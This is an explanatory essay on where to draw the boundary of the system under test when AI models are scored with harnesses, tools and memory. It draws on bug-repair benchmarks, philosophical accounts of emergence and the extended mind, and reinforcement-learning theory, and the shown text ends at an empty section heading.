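# Where the system ends: choosing a boundary when evaluating AI models with scaffolding, tools and memory

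## What is being tested when a model is tested

To evaluate an artificial intelligence system, an evaluator gives it an input and applies a grading rule to the output. A few years ago, most language model evaluations consisted of one question and one answer. Evaluators now also set tasks that take dozens of steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program. For these tasks, the model works inside other software that prepares its input, carries out its commands and ends the run. The grade depends on both the model and this software, so the evaluator has to choose what the grade applies to, and more than one choice is defensible.

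The model is the trained network, a fixed set of numbers called weights that turns an input text or image into an output. On its own it has no memory between calls and no loop, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. It answers one prompt and stops. The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls, manages its context and decides when to stop. A tool is a program or service that the model can call through the harness, such as a code interpreter or a search engine. Memory is information stored outside the weights that the harness gives back to the model later, within one task or across tasks. A model together with at least one other component is a composite. The boundary separates the components that count as the system under test from those that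 count as its environment.

Usage varies. Many engineers say "scaffold" for the harness, while Hugging Face's glossary uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs the model. According to the glossary, makers of coding products also call everything except the model the harness. This broad sense is more useful for evaluation because either layer can change a score.

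### One bug, from report to score

Many tests of bug repair follow the pattern of *SWE-bench* (2023). Each task pairs an issue, a user's written report of a fault, with a copy of the program's code from the time of the report. The required output is a patch, a file that lists which lines to change and how. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early harness for this task in great detail. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the harness of OpenAI's coding product Codex, and *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of thirteen open harnesses, including both of these.

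A run begins with the harness, before the model has produced anything. SWE-agent writes an opening text that describes the available commands and the answer format. It may add the full record of an earlier successful repair as a demonstration, and then it gives the issue, with instructions and some tips on strategy. Codex similarly provides tool definitions, a description of the folders that commands may change, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder. None of this comes from the model, and another engineer would have written it differently.

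In SWE-agent, the model first produces text containing a "thought" and a command, such as one to open a file. The harness, not the model, carries out the command. It extracts the command from the text, runs it inside a container (a sealed-off computing environment), appends the result to the record so far and calls the model again with the longer input. The harness also shapes the result. Its file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. On a plain command line, opening a file could have filled the model's input with the entire file, most of it irrelevant. Similarly, a search with more than 50 hits returns only a suggestion to write a more specific query.

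Harnesses vary widely in how much of the work they leave to the model. Rombaut counted between 0 and 37 tools that the model can call, depending on the harness. Aider gives the model none, and the user picks the files to work on. This means a person has to find the fault, whereas SWE-agent leaves that to the model.

When the model issues an edit, SWE-agent applies it and runs a linter, a program that checks code for syntax errors. If the edit has introduced an error, the harness undoes the edit and sends the model the error message, the code as it would have looked and the original code. The model then tries again. If the model's output is in the wrong format, the harness returns an error message and calls the model again until it gives a valid answer, then removes all but the first of those messages. A finished patch may therefore be correct because of a check that the model did not run,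 and the model's later input omits most of its earlier mistakes. The linter also restricts the order in which the model can make changes. Yang and colleagues describe a patch that should remove an argument from a function. Deleting the argument from the function's first line while the body still uses it counts as an error, so the model must make both changes in a single edit or change the body first.

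Every command and result lengthens the input, which must fit within the context window, the largest number of tokens (the numbered fragments of text a model processes) that one call can hold, including output. SWE-agent shortens each result older than the last five to a single line. Rombaut grouped the thirteen harnesses by strategy and identified seven strategies. The simplest is to do nothing, as in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal harness from the SWE-agent team, which crashes when the input overflows. Once the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. Google's Gemini CLI has a model summarise the history, then makes another call to check whether the summary lost anything important. Cline includes trimming among the tools the model can call.

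Notes that need to outlast a task must be stored outside the context window. SWE-agent keeps no such notes, so each task starts with a blank record. In Gemini CLI, the model can call a tool that adds a line to a file, which the harness loads into later sessions. Codex uses two additional models that work in the background, one to extract points from recent sessions and the other to merge them. The main model has no part in choosing what to keep. Rombaut noticed that most harnesses for benchmarks lack such memory, while most harnesses for daily use have it. A test that starts every task afresh provides no evidence about how months of accumulated notes affect a product.

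Some harnesses retry the whole task, and SWE-agent can use a different model for the second attempt. Agentless, a harness with a fixed sequence of stages, has the model write 20 candidate patches by default and chooses among them by majority vote. In such runs, "the model's answer" is ambiguous, because more than one model may have attempted the task or the harness may have chosen among several answers.

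SWE-agent stops when the model issues a "submit" command or when the run has cost more than a set amount, which was four dollars in the original experiments. In the second case, the harness submits whatever edits exist, so a patch can pass even though the model never submitted it. Codex stops when the model returns a message to the user without requesting another tool call.

Then the grading software applies the patch and runs the program's tests. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) distinguishes fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the patch and should now pass, from pass-to-pass tests, which passed before and should still pass. A task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and all of these tests pass, and the score is the share of tasks resolved. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers had already run the tests on the developers' own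 fix to confirm that the fail-to-pass tests do switch from failing to passing. People also call the grading software a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an "evaluation harness", which hands out tasks and grades them, from an "agent harness", the software that lets a model act. The same guide separates the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the final state of the environment, and the tests examine only the outcome.

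### Four places to draw the line

In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Trott asks whether a Python interpreter belongs to the system that uses it or to that system's environment, and finds no easy answer. An evaluator has roughly four practical choices of boundary, each wider than the one before.

The narrowest boundary includes only the weights and the code needed to feed text in and take predictions out. It suits someone who wants to learn what training alone can produce. Trott's example is theory of mind, the capacity to represent other people's mental states. If a network trained only to predict text behaves as though it had this capacity, that lends some support to the view that exposure to language is enough to produce it. If the behaviour appears only after engineers attach a separate working memory, most of that support is lost. But testing the weights alone cannot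 show how often a product will fix a bug, because weights cannot open a file or run a test.

Few outsiders have that kind of access to a commercial model. They send requests to a provider's server, which adds material of its own. At OpenAI, according to Bolin, the client supplies the tool definitions and instructions, while the server adds a system message and sets the order of all three, which come before anything the user has typed. The server also offers web search and can compress a long conversation into an encrypted item that the client passes back unread. A second boundary therefore includes both the model and its provider's settings. It suits a developer who wants to know what they would get by paying for the service. But if the answers change from one month to the next, an evaluator using this boundary cannot tell whether the provider changed the weights or the system message.

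The third boundary encloses the model with its harness, tools and memory. Anthropic uses this boundary when it defines evaluating "an agent" as evaluating the harness and the model working together. Testing the whole system can show how often it repairs bugs of a given kind and at what cost, which is most of what a buyer of a coding product needs to know. It doesn't show how much of the success is due to the model. Trott points out that a model that can call a calculator will probably do sums more accurately than one that cannot. A reader who concludes that language models are good at arithmetic will be wrong about the model without the calculator. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes a similar difficulty among developers who run a standard benchmark on their own coding system, see the overall result shift slightly and cannot explain the change.

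The boundary of such a composite is also debatable. Trott thinks it odd to count the whole internet as part of a model with a search tool, and suggests counting the model, its calls and at least the pages it retrieved during the operation. Memory raises a similar problem. Notes from last month's tasks could count as part of the system or as part of its history, and evaluators have to choose one.

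The widest boundary includes the deployment, with its safeguards and people. In Aider, the user reviews every change before it takes effect. Cline's settings range from requiring human approval for particular kinds of command to requiring none. Codex uses a second model to assess the risk of tool calls. Safeguards may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which restricts what commands can touch, applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. An evaluator who includes all this can estimate how often a damaging command reaches a real machine at a particular company. That estimate is a poor guide to what the same model would do with approvals switched off, and perhaps not a much better guide to what would happen at a company whose staff approve requests more readily.

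### Properties of the whole

A property is emergent when a whole has it and its parts lack it. Bug repair seems to fit this definition, because the model cannot change a file and the harness cannot compose a fix, but together they repair the program. Much of the writing on AI instead calls an ability emergent when it is absent from smaller models and appears suddenly in larger ones. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, illustrate this use with a definition from Wei and colleagues. The first sense is the relevant one for composites because it compares a whole with its own parts, rather than a model with smaller models.

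Krakauer and colleagues would call bug repair emergent only if the whole allowed a new, shorter description that still predicted its behaviour, as fluid dynamics describes a liquid without following each molecule. They also remark that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because designers aimed at the behaviour from the start. Both points have some force here, since engineers assemble these composites for exactly the job they do. The less demanding definition is still enough to show why the boundary matters. The composite repairs bugs but the weights alone do not, so whether the system has this property depends on which of them is the system.

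People disagree about what sets a system's boundary. On an extrinsic account, an outside observer chooses it, and on an intrinsic account, the system's own organisation fixes it. In an account of emergence that bears on this dispute, Alex Ryan ties emergent properties to scope, meaning the components included and the period considered.

### What the published number leaves out

Published scores are usually listed with only the model's name. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice as reporting one number for each pair of model and benchmark and crediting that number to the model. Readers then use it to compare models across papers, follow the field's progress on the benchmark, and decide what to deploy. Zhang and colleagues argue that only the last use, which treats the number as a property of the model and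 harness together, is currently well defined. That seems right, but the number helps a buyer only if the buyer runs the same harness as the evaluator.

Zhang and colleagues accept that nobody deploys a model without a harness, but they argue that comparisons should still separate the two. A table that ranks models is a claim about models, and readers cannot assess it without knowing what else differed between the rows. They propose that every submission include a "harness card" describing the run's budgets, tools, context and memory handling, retry rules, logs, output checks and the points at which a person must approve an action. Most of these items correspond to steps in the bug repair above, but the approval points belong to the deployment.

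Evaluators outside the companies could not always fill in such a card. Rombaut left Claude Code and Cursor, two widely used coding products, out of his survey because he could not inspect their source code. An outsider can give the name and version of such a product's harness but cannot list everything inside the boundary.

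## Philosophical arguments: does the observer choose the boundary?

A harness card could list every component that took part in a run and still not settle which of them make up the system that did the task. An evaluator could pick whichever boundary is most convenient. Some philosophers and systems researchers think this gives the observer too much freedom, while others doubt that any better-founded boundary exists. Alex Ryan, whose research was part of an Australian defence programme on complex systems, proposed an explicit rule for drawing boundaries. It is a good place to start because anyone can try it on an example.

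### Scope, resolution and state

Writers on emergence usually speak of levels, with birds on one level and the flock on the next. Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, objects that this is circular, because people identify the levels by the same emergent properties that the levels are supposed to explain. He replaces levels with scope, resolution and state. Scope covers which components are inside the boundary and what period is considered. Resolution is the smallest difference between two arrangements of the components that a description can distinguish. A state is the information that distinguishes one arrangement from the others at a given moment and resolution. If a description distinguishes n equally likely arrangements, each state carries log n units of information, so a finer description of the same components carries more.

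Ryan then compares two descriptions, a "macrostate" and a "microstate". The macrostate has a coarser resolution, a broader scope, or both. A property is emergent if the macrostate has it and the microstate lacks it. Ryan admits that this definition is trivial as it stands, since for almost any macrostate, some microstate is narrow enough to lack one of its properties. He asks whether changing the resolution or the scope can produce a property that is really new.

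If the scope stays the same and only the resolution changes, some function C converts each microstate into its macrostate. Anyone who can detect the property in the macrostate can therefore detect it in the microstate by applying C. Ryan calls such a property only weakly emergent and regards it as a limitation of the observer, even when C is very hard to find or the quickest way to get from one description to the other is to simulate the whole process step by step. For example, "the model misread the error message twice" is a coarse description of a transcript thousands of tokens long. It is much easier to use than the tokens, but it adds no information. By Ryan's definitions, the shorter predictive description that Krakauer and colleagues look for gives weak emergence at most, as long as it covers the same components.

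Now suppose the resolution stays the same and the scope widens. Ryan's examples are mathematical. A Möbius strip, a loop with a single twist, has only one side. If someone divides it into triangles and removes any one of them, the rest has two sides. Another example is a scheme for sharing a secret number. In its simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each of several people holds one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. With suitable arithmetic, a single point leaves every possible secret equally likely. This counts as a pure case under measures of synergy. Scope in time works the same way. If a sequence repeats every P steps, an observer must see at least P + 1 steps to see any repetition.

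No function like C can recover these properties from a smaller set of components, because they consist in a relation that the smaller set does not contain. Ryan calls them novel emergent properties. The minimal macrostate of such a property is the description with the smallest scope in which the property still appears, so no proper subset of the components has it. He thinks that the minimal macrostate doesn't depend on what any observer knows, which makes novel emergence at least partly a feature of the world. He doesn't call it wholly a feature of the world because his framework uses some concepts that the observer brings to it.

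### The lock and the key

Ryan argues that opening a door is a novel emergent property of a key and its matching lock together. Some writers call it an "emergent behaviour" of the key, one that the key shows only in certain surroundings, because a description of the key alone would not include it. Ryan considers this a mistake because it credits one component with a property of a larger system. He makes the same point about the smell of ammonia, a popular example of emergence because nitrogen and hydrogen have no smell. The smell depends on receptors in the human nose as well as on the gas, so widening the scope from the atoms to the molecule is not enough to account for it.

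"The model repairs bugs" has the same form as "the key opens the door", because the harness carries out the edits. Ryan accepts that it is often convenient to keep the boundary fixed and talk about a component's behaviour, as long as everyone is clear about the wider scope. A table of scores that lists only model names does not make that scope clear.

Ryan suspects that people usually draw boundaries by habit. They cut where the interactions look weakest, choose a resolution they can handle, and credit whatever emerges to the things inside the cut. Since they rarely state any of this, nobody gets a chance to criticise it. His own procedure starts from the properties:

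1. List the properties that identify the system.
2. For each property, find the minimal macrostate and note its scope.
3. Take the union of these scopes as the boundary.
4. Describe the system at least as finely as the most detailed of the minimal macrostates.

If Sᵢ is the minimal scope of property i, the boundary for n properties is the union S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ. Nobody can list every property of a real system, but Ryan replies that a partial list still gives a lower bound, because adding a property can enlarge the union but never shrink it.

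### A model, an interpreter and a file of notes

Suppose an evaluator is studying a model M, a code interpreter T and a file of notes N. Task 1 is to rephrase a sentence, which M can do alone. Task 2 is to report the output of a program that runs for a million steps, which requires M and T. Task 3 is to give the name that a user chose for a project last week, which requires M and N. To keep the example small, the software that connects M to T counts as part of T, and the software that connects M to N counts as part of N. The properties on the evaluator's list are "solves task 1", "solves task 2" and "solves task 3".

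The minimal scope for task 1 is {M}. For task 2 it is {M, T}, because M cannot reliably work through a million steps and T does nothing until it receives a command. For task 3 it is {M, N}. Ryan's rule then gives a boundary for every possible list.

| Tasks on the list | Union of minimal scopes | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {M} | {M} |
| 2 | {M, T} | {M, T} |
| 3 | {M, N} | {M, N} |
| 1 and 2 | {M} ∪ {M, T} | {M, T} |
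| 1 and 3 | {M} ∪ {M, N} | {M, N} |
| 2 and 3 | {M, T} ∪ {M, N} | {M, T, N} |
| 1, 2 and 3 | {M} ∪ {M, T} ∪ {M, N} | {M, T, N} |

No single task needs both T and N, but a list that includes tasks 2 and 3 puts both inside the boundary. One of those tasks requires M and T and the other requires M and N, so {M, T, N} is the smallest set of components that can do both. The ability to do task 1 is not an emergent property at this resolution, because M alone has it. It would be emergent if the evaluator treated the individual weights as components, but the boundary for task 1 would still enclose only M.

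The time span also depends on how the property is worded. If the project's name is already in N, today's session is enough to show task 3. If the property is "learns a name in one session and uses it in a later one", the scope has to include both sessions, just as it has to include more than one period of the repeating sequence.

If a second interpreter, T′, can replace T, task 2 has two minimal macrostates, {M, T} and {M, T′}. Ryan notes that interchangeable components have this effect, but his formula for the boundary uses one scope per property. With tasks 2 and 3 on the list, the boundary could be {M, T, N} or {M, T′, N}, and the rule does not determine which. If the boundary includes both interpreters, the evaluator could remove either one without losing a task. The components shared by the two candidates, {M, N}, cannot do task 2.

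The lower bound has a problem too. Suppose task 4 is to draw a chart that only T′ can draw. An evaluator who chose {M, T} for task 2 must now expand the boundary to {M, T, T′}, while one who chose {M, T′} can keep it. The two evaluators have different boundaries for the same task list, and {M, T} is not a lower bound on {M, T′}.

The evaluator can make the boundary unique again by adding a property to the list. Ryan observes that engineers build redundancy into most systems, which therefore contain more than the minimal macrostate. A suitable property is "solves task 2 even when one interpreter fails", whose minimal scope is {M, T, T′}. But only someone who cares about failures, such as a company that depends on the product, has a reason to add this property.

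The union can also fail when an added component stops the system from doing a task. Suppose that M, once it has an interpreter, tries to do task 1 by writing code and fails. The minimal scope for task 1 is still {M}, so for tasks 1 and 2 the rule gives {M, T}, a system that cannot do task 1. Ryan's rule guarantees that each property on the list belongs to some part of the system, but not that the whole system has them all. An evaluator can check that only by running the whole system.

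Real evaluations add a further difficulty because evaluators measure success as a rate. If M alone solved 30% of problems like task 2, and M with T solved 90%, then whether the property needs T would depend on the success rate the evaluator required. Ryan accepts that the scope of a statistical property is somewhat arbitrary, and suggests giving a lower and an upper bound instead. He also warns that choosing coarse components can make the scope too large. Task 3 needs N, but perhaps only one line of it. If each line counted as a component, the boundary would include that line and leave out the rest of N, as Trott suggests for retrieved web pages.

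### How much Ryan leaves to the observer

Ryan writes that boundaries drawn by his rule are not arbitrary and reflect features of the system that are independent of the observer. He also writes that the observer decides which properties to associate with the system. The two statements are compatible if the claim is conditional: once someone has fixed the list, the facts about the components fix the boundary. Whether {M} can do task 2 is not a matter of taste. Whether task 2 belongs on the list is up to whoever writes it. (Formal work on the frame-dependence of agency has a similar conditional structure.)

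This puts Ryan between the extrinsic and intrinsic accounts. He gives the observer more choice than his own summary suggests, since the observer in the example above also chose the components, the pass mark and one of two interchangeable interpreters. But that choice is limited. An evaluator who chooses a benchmark of bug repairs has in effect chosen the properties, and would need a different benchmark to justify treating the weights alone as the system.

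### The electricity supply and the task itself

One objection to Ryan's rule is that it includes too much. M cannot do any of the tasks without a power supply, servers and cooling, so these belong to every minimal macrostate. The rule also seems to include the task. Repairing a program requires a faulty program, just as opening a lock requires a lock, so by that reasoning the faulty program is part of the system that repairs it.

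Ryan appears to accept much of this. For machines built from levers and pulleys, he counts the energy source along with the parts. He adds that if a machine's function is a behaviour, that function is formally a property of the larger system in which people use the machine. His position is consistent, but it makes the rule less useful to an evaluator, who wants to separate the thing under test from the test.

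The natural repair is to put the background into the property, but then the rule no longer restricts the choice of boundary. "Solves task 2 when it has power" has a minimal scope of {M, T}, which leaves out the power supply. Adding the interpreter to the condition, as in "solves task 2 when it has power and an interpreter", reduces the minimal scope to {M}. The evaluator can obtain almost any boundary by choosing what to write after "when".

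Perhaps some components have a better claim than others to be part of the background. A change in the voltage will either stop the run or leave it unaffected, whereas a change in what T returns will turn one answer into another. This is a reason to leave out the electricity and keep the interpreter, but it doesn't justify leaving out the task, because a different program also produces a different repair. To exclude the task, the evaluator has to rely on the purpose of a test, which is to see how the same system handles different tasks.

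Another defence is that if every model in a table has the same power supply, the supply cannot explain why one scored higher than another. The same argument would justify leaving out a shared harness only if the harness helped every model equally, which evaluators should measure rather than assume.

In *A Synthesis and a Practical Approach to Complex Systems*, Brodu finds scope and resolution attractive as replacements for levels, but objects more generally that they leave the main issue, the relations between the components, unsolved. The trouble with electricity supports his objection, because Ryan's rule identifies a component as necessary without accounting for what it contributes.

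### Emergence that depends on what the observer knows

Other writers give the observer a larger role than choosing a list. In Peter Cariani's "emergence relative to a model", an observer has a model, meaning a theory, of how a system behaves, and emergence occurs when the system departs from that model. In *Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines*, Cariani treats novelty as dependent on the observer. His thesis, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions*, distinguishes emergence relative to a model from computational and thermodynamic conceptions of emergence.

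The idea comes with a practical test. According to *Emergence and explanation* (1997), a system that only recombines what it already has needs no new observables, meaning quantities that the observer must track. A system that creates something basic and new does need them, and each independent observable adds one dimension to the observer's theory. Suppose an evaluator predicts M's outputs from its prompts. If someone connects N and the same prompt then produces different answers on Monday and Friday, the evaluator has to track the contents of N as well to predict them. Whether or not this counts as emergence, the evaluator can learn from the failed prediction that something outside the boundary affects the result, even when the provider doesn't disclose what changed.

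*Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, by Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, makes the observer's surprise part of the test for emergence. The test has three conditions: a designer describes the local interactions in one language, an observer who knows the design describes the global behaviour in another, and the observer is surprised because the link between the two is not obvious. Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells, passes the test. It turns left or right according to the colour of the cell it lands on, repaints the cell and moves on. Over tens of thousands of moves it builds a "highway", a pattern that repeats without end. A robot that follows walls by combining two rules, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, fails because an observer who knows the rules can easily predict the result.

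Ronald and colleagues, who use surprise as a test for emergence, call simulated flocking a clear case when it first appeared in 1987, but suggest that it may no longer pass because animators have used the technique so widely. The programs had not changed in any relevant way. By the same test, bug repair would be emergent for an engineer who had never seen it but not for a colleague who had seen it a thousand times. Surprise may be a reasonable guide to what deserves an explanation, but two evaluators could not use it to agree on what a score applies to.

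The most recent version comes from robotics. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) describes three observers who see the same six objects moving steadily round a circle. The first believes the objects are parts of a single rigid wheel, and sees no emergence. The second believes outside forces carry six separate objects along, which the paper classifies as "nominal" emergence. The third believes each object senses the others and steers accordingly, which counts as "weak" emergence. Vega and Nowzari conclude that emergence depends on the observer's knowledge of the inner workings as well as on scope and resolution. Their definition of scope matches Ryan's word for word.

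The example seems to support a weaker conclusion. The observers disagree because they cannot see inside, and at least two of them are wrong. If someone opened the casing and found a wheel, the disagreement would end. The definitions of the types refer to how the objects actually interact, so the observers differ only in their guesses about the type. Outsiders cannot see inside a closed coding product either, which is a good reason to ask for disclosure but does not show that the observer creates the boundary.

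Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, try to specify how much emergence depends on the observer. They treat the observer as a system that can compute and has a formal theory, and they measure emergence by the information that cannot be compressed away. For deterministic, computable systems, they prove that the result depends on the observer's theory but not on the programming language or the method of measurement. They also prove that if the emergent information grows without limit and fast enough, the behaviour eventually counts as emergent for every possible theory. Emergence can therefore depend on the observer without being arbitrary. However, the result about all observers holds only in the limit, whereas a coding run ends after a set time or when its budget runs out.

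These writers discuss observers, theories and surprise, and mainly ask when to call something emergent. An evaluator could accept all their claims and still need a separate argument about where the system ends.

### Borders that the system fixes for itself

On an intrinsic account, the observer's list of tasks is irrelevant, because the system already has a border. The best-known example is integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. In this theory, Φ is the degree to which a set of elements as a whole constrains its own past and future states, beyond what its parts would do if the set were cut at its weakest point. Where candidate sets overlap, only the one with the highest Φ counts as a system. If A and B together had a Φ of 3, and adding C lowered it to 2, the border would run around A and B, and an observer who included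 C would be mistaken.

If the theory is right, it removes the choice that Ryan leaves open, but it doesn't help much with a benchmark. Its supporters apply it to physical elements such as neurons and transistors, not to programs, so its borders might enclose small pieces of circuitry inside a server and divide M. It is also a theory about consciousness, whereas the evaluator needs to know which components produced the answer. M and T can solve task 2 by exchanging a few lines of text, even if the exchange barely integrates them.

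An older intrinsic account comes from biology. An autopoietic system is one that has a boundary in space and can reproduce itself, as a living cell does. Brodu reports that people who tried to apply the definition had trouble deciding where the boundary lies and how much may pass through it. A coding composite doesn't maintain or reproduce itself in this way, so on this account it probably has no border of its own.

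Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, also want to keep personal judgement out, and classify kinds of emergence by how states change over time. They point out that there are a very large number of ways to divide a system into parts, and they use its dynamics to find the right one. Each part should have its own identity, so that one can describe the whole as the parts' own behaviour plus their interactions. M, T and N fit this standard well. An evaluator can use it to identify the parts, but not to decide how many of them to count as the system.

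Ronald and colleagues quote the physicist James Crutchfield as saying that newness is in the eye of an observer. Crutchfield uses "intrinsic emergence" for cases in which the system itself uses the pattern that has appeared. His example is a market where traders act on prices that their own trading has produced. "Intrinsic" here refers to who benefits from the pattern, and a market could show intrinsic emergence wherever an economist drew its boundary.

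### Otto's notebook

Philosophers of mind have had a similar argument about people and their tools. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) ask where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players rotate a shape on the screen partly to find out whether it fits. Turning it 90 degrees this way takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, compared with about 1,000 in the head. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process that would count as thinking in the head should also count as thinking outside it. They describe the person and the object as a coupled system, and note that removing the object lowers performance, as removing part of the brain would.

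Clark and Chalmers's most famous case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory, because the information plays the same role for both. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this claim about beliefs, which she finds more contentious, from the claim that a device such as a calculator can be part of someone's processing. In the earlier example, T resembles the calculator and N resembles the notebook.

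One objection is that real cognitive abilities are portable, and a person can lose a notebook. Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy with this picture of a "Naked Mind", but they answer that reliable access is what matters, and that brains fail too. They list four features of Otto's case:

- He rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts it automatically.
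- He consciously endorsed it at some time in the past.

They are unsure whether belief requires the last feature. A file of notes that the harness loads into every session would have the first two. An evaluator can plant a false note to test whether the model accepts what it reads there. The last feature is the most doubtful. In Codex, background models decide what to keep, so the main model may never have endorsed a note in any sense.

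Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that coupling is not constitution, meaning that a process can interact closely with a thinking person without being part of the thinking. Their analogy is a thermostat, in which a metal strip expands as the room warms. The strip and the room affect each other continually, but the expansion happens only in the strip. Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", a criterion for deciding what belongs to cognition. They propose that cognitive states have content of their own, whereas the words in a notebook have only the meaning people give them.

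Clark and Chalmers can reply that their argument never relied on coupling alone. On their view, Otto's notebook qualifies as part of his mind because of the role it plays, and the room plays no such role for the strip. The dispute is then about which roles count. In a doctoral thesis, John O'Regan argues that requiring underived content cannot settle whether outside objects are part of thinking or merely enable it, and that the debate has stagnated.

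The objection also counts against Ryan's rule. Ryan, like Clark and Chalmers, looks at what happens when someone removes a component, but the loss of an ability shows only that the component was needed. Removing the power supply would cause the same loss. Still, an evaluator can often report a result without deciding which components constitute the system. An evaluator who says that M knows the project's name takes a side, because the name is in N. The evaluator can instead report that M gives the name when the harness loads N and fails when it doesn't, which tells a buyer what to expect and leaves the philosophical question open.

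## Formal results: what changes when the boundary moves

The statement "M gives the project's name when the harness loads N" is true wherever the boundary is drawn, but many quantities in the theory of learning agents depend on where it is drawn. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) works out which ones change when a component moves from the agent to its environment and everything else stays the same.

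### The same game on two screens

Jiang writes about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (below 1) for every step of delay. A value function gives the expected return from a particular starting point. For example, Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the best possible policy.

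Q* has to satisfy a consistency condition called the Bellman equation. The value of an action equals the reward r it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′, averaged over chance (E):

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′) ], where the maximum is over the next action a′.

Q* is unknown during learning, so a learning algorithm works with a candidate function f. If f replaces Q* on both sides of the equation, the gap between the two sides is the Bellman error of f. Many learning algorithms are designed to make this error small.

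Jiang's main example is a program that learns to play video games. Programmers usually shrink the game's screen before they pass it to the network. This step could belong to the environment, so that the states are small screens, or to the agent, so that the states are full-size screens. The program runs in exactly the same way in both cases. However, two full-size screens may differ only in a detail that disappears when they shrink. If that detail matters to the game, the two screens have different values when the shrinking belongs to the agent, but share a single value when it belongs to the environment.

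Jiang then reduces the problem to one step and one action. Situations A and B are equally likely, and the reward is 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner cannot tell A from B and can only predict 0.5. The agent faces one state with a random reward if whatever hides the difference belongs to the environment, but two states, each with a fixed reward, if it belongs to the agent.

A standard theorem guarantees that the learned policy's return is at least v* − 2√(C(ε + ε′)). Here v* is the best possible return, ε is the error from limited data, and ε′ is the mean squared gap between Q* and the closest function the learner can represent. C measures how well the data cover the possible actions. In this example, v* is 0.5, ε is 0 and C is 1 for both boundaries, but ε′ is 0 for one and 0.25 for the other.

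| Quantity | Hidden by the environment | Hidden by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.5 | 1 in A, 0 in B |
| Bellman error of the prediction 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Guaranteed return | 0.5 | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 |
| Actual average return | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Since rewards are never negative, a guarantee of −0.5 is worthless. Nothing about the learner has changed.

Jiang lists the quantities that depend on the boundary: the value functions, the best policy and its return, and Bellman errors. The return of a fixed policy does not depend on it, because anyone can run the policy many times and average the returns. The best return can change because moving the boundary changes what the hypothetical best agent can see. Suppose the example had two actions, one that gives a reward of 1 in A and another that gives a reward of 1 in B. An agent that could tell A from B would always get 1, while one that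 could not would average 0.5.

A pass rate resembles the return of a fixed policy, so calling the interpreter part of the environment doesn't change how many tasks M and T solve together. Removing the interpreter might, but then a different program is running. Moving the boundary can, however, change any claim about how far a system falls short of the best possible agent. SWE-agent's 100-line file viewer, for example, is a pre-processing step like the shrunken screen. If the viewer belongs to the environment, the best possible agent also sees 100 lines at a time, but if it belongs to the agent, the system is compared with an agent that sees whole files. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do therefore have to state what they would allow it to see.

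At one extreme, the state includes the random numbers the program will use. Every game then involves no chance, and the best policy is that of a player who knows every dice roll in advance. Jiang shows that such a player can be useless as a teacher. If seeing hidden information lets it win from any final position, it has no reason to steer towards positions that would help a pupil who lacks that information.

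### What the boundary-invariant analysis keeps

Jiang also shows that a theory can do without these quantities. His alternative analysis uses only the outputs of the functions available to the learner, averaged over data the learner could naturally collect, and never refers to the value of an individual state. In the example with A and B, the average prediction must equal the average reward, and fitting the data by least squares must be able to find the right function. With either boundary, the prediction 0.5 meets both conditions and the guaranteed return is 0.5. Jiang proves a similar guarantee for fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm for tasks with many steps.

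The tradeoff is that the new guarantee compares the learned policy with one derived from a suitable function in the learner's own collection, rather than with the best policy on some chosen boundary. Jiang doesn't recommend giving up the older kind of analysis, which makes stronger assumptions and is easier to work with.

He does find a problem with one common assumption, that the learner's collection of functions includes Q*. His Proposition 10 proves that ordinary data cannot always confirm this. Suppose every reward is one or zero, and there are so many states that none appears twice in the data. The data look the same whether each reward was a coin toss, so that a value of 0.5 is exactly right, or the state determined it, so that 0.5 is always wrong. No algorithm can reliably do much better than guess which. Someone who could return to the same state and try again would soon find out.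 Evaluators can rerun a task, but they have to decide what to restore (the files, the notes or even the random seed), and by doing so they choose a boundary.

### Four conditions for being an agent

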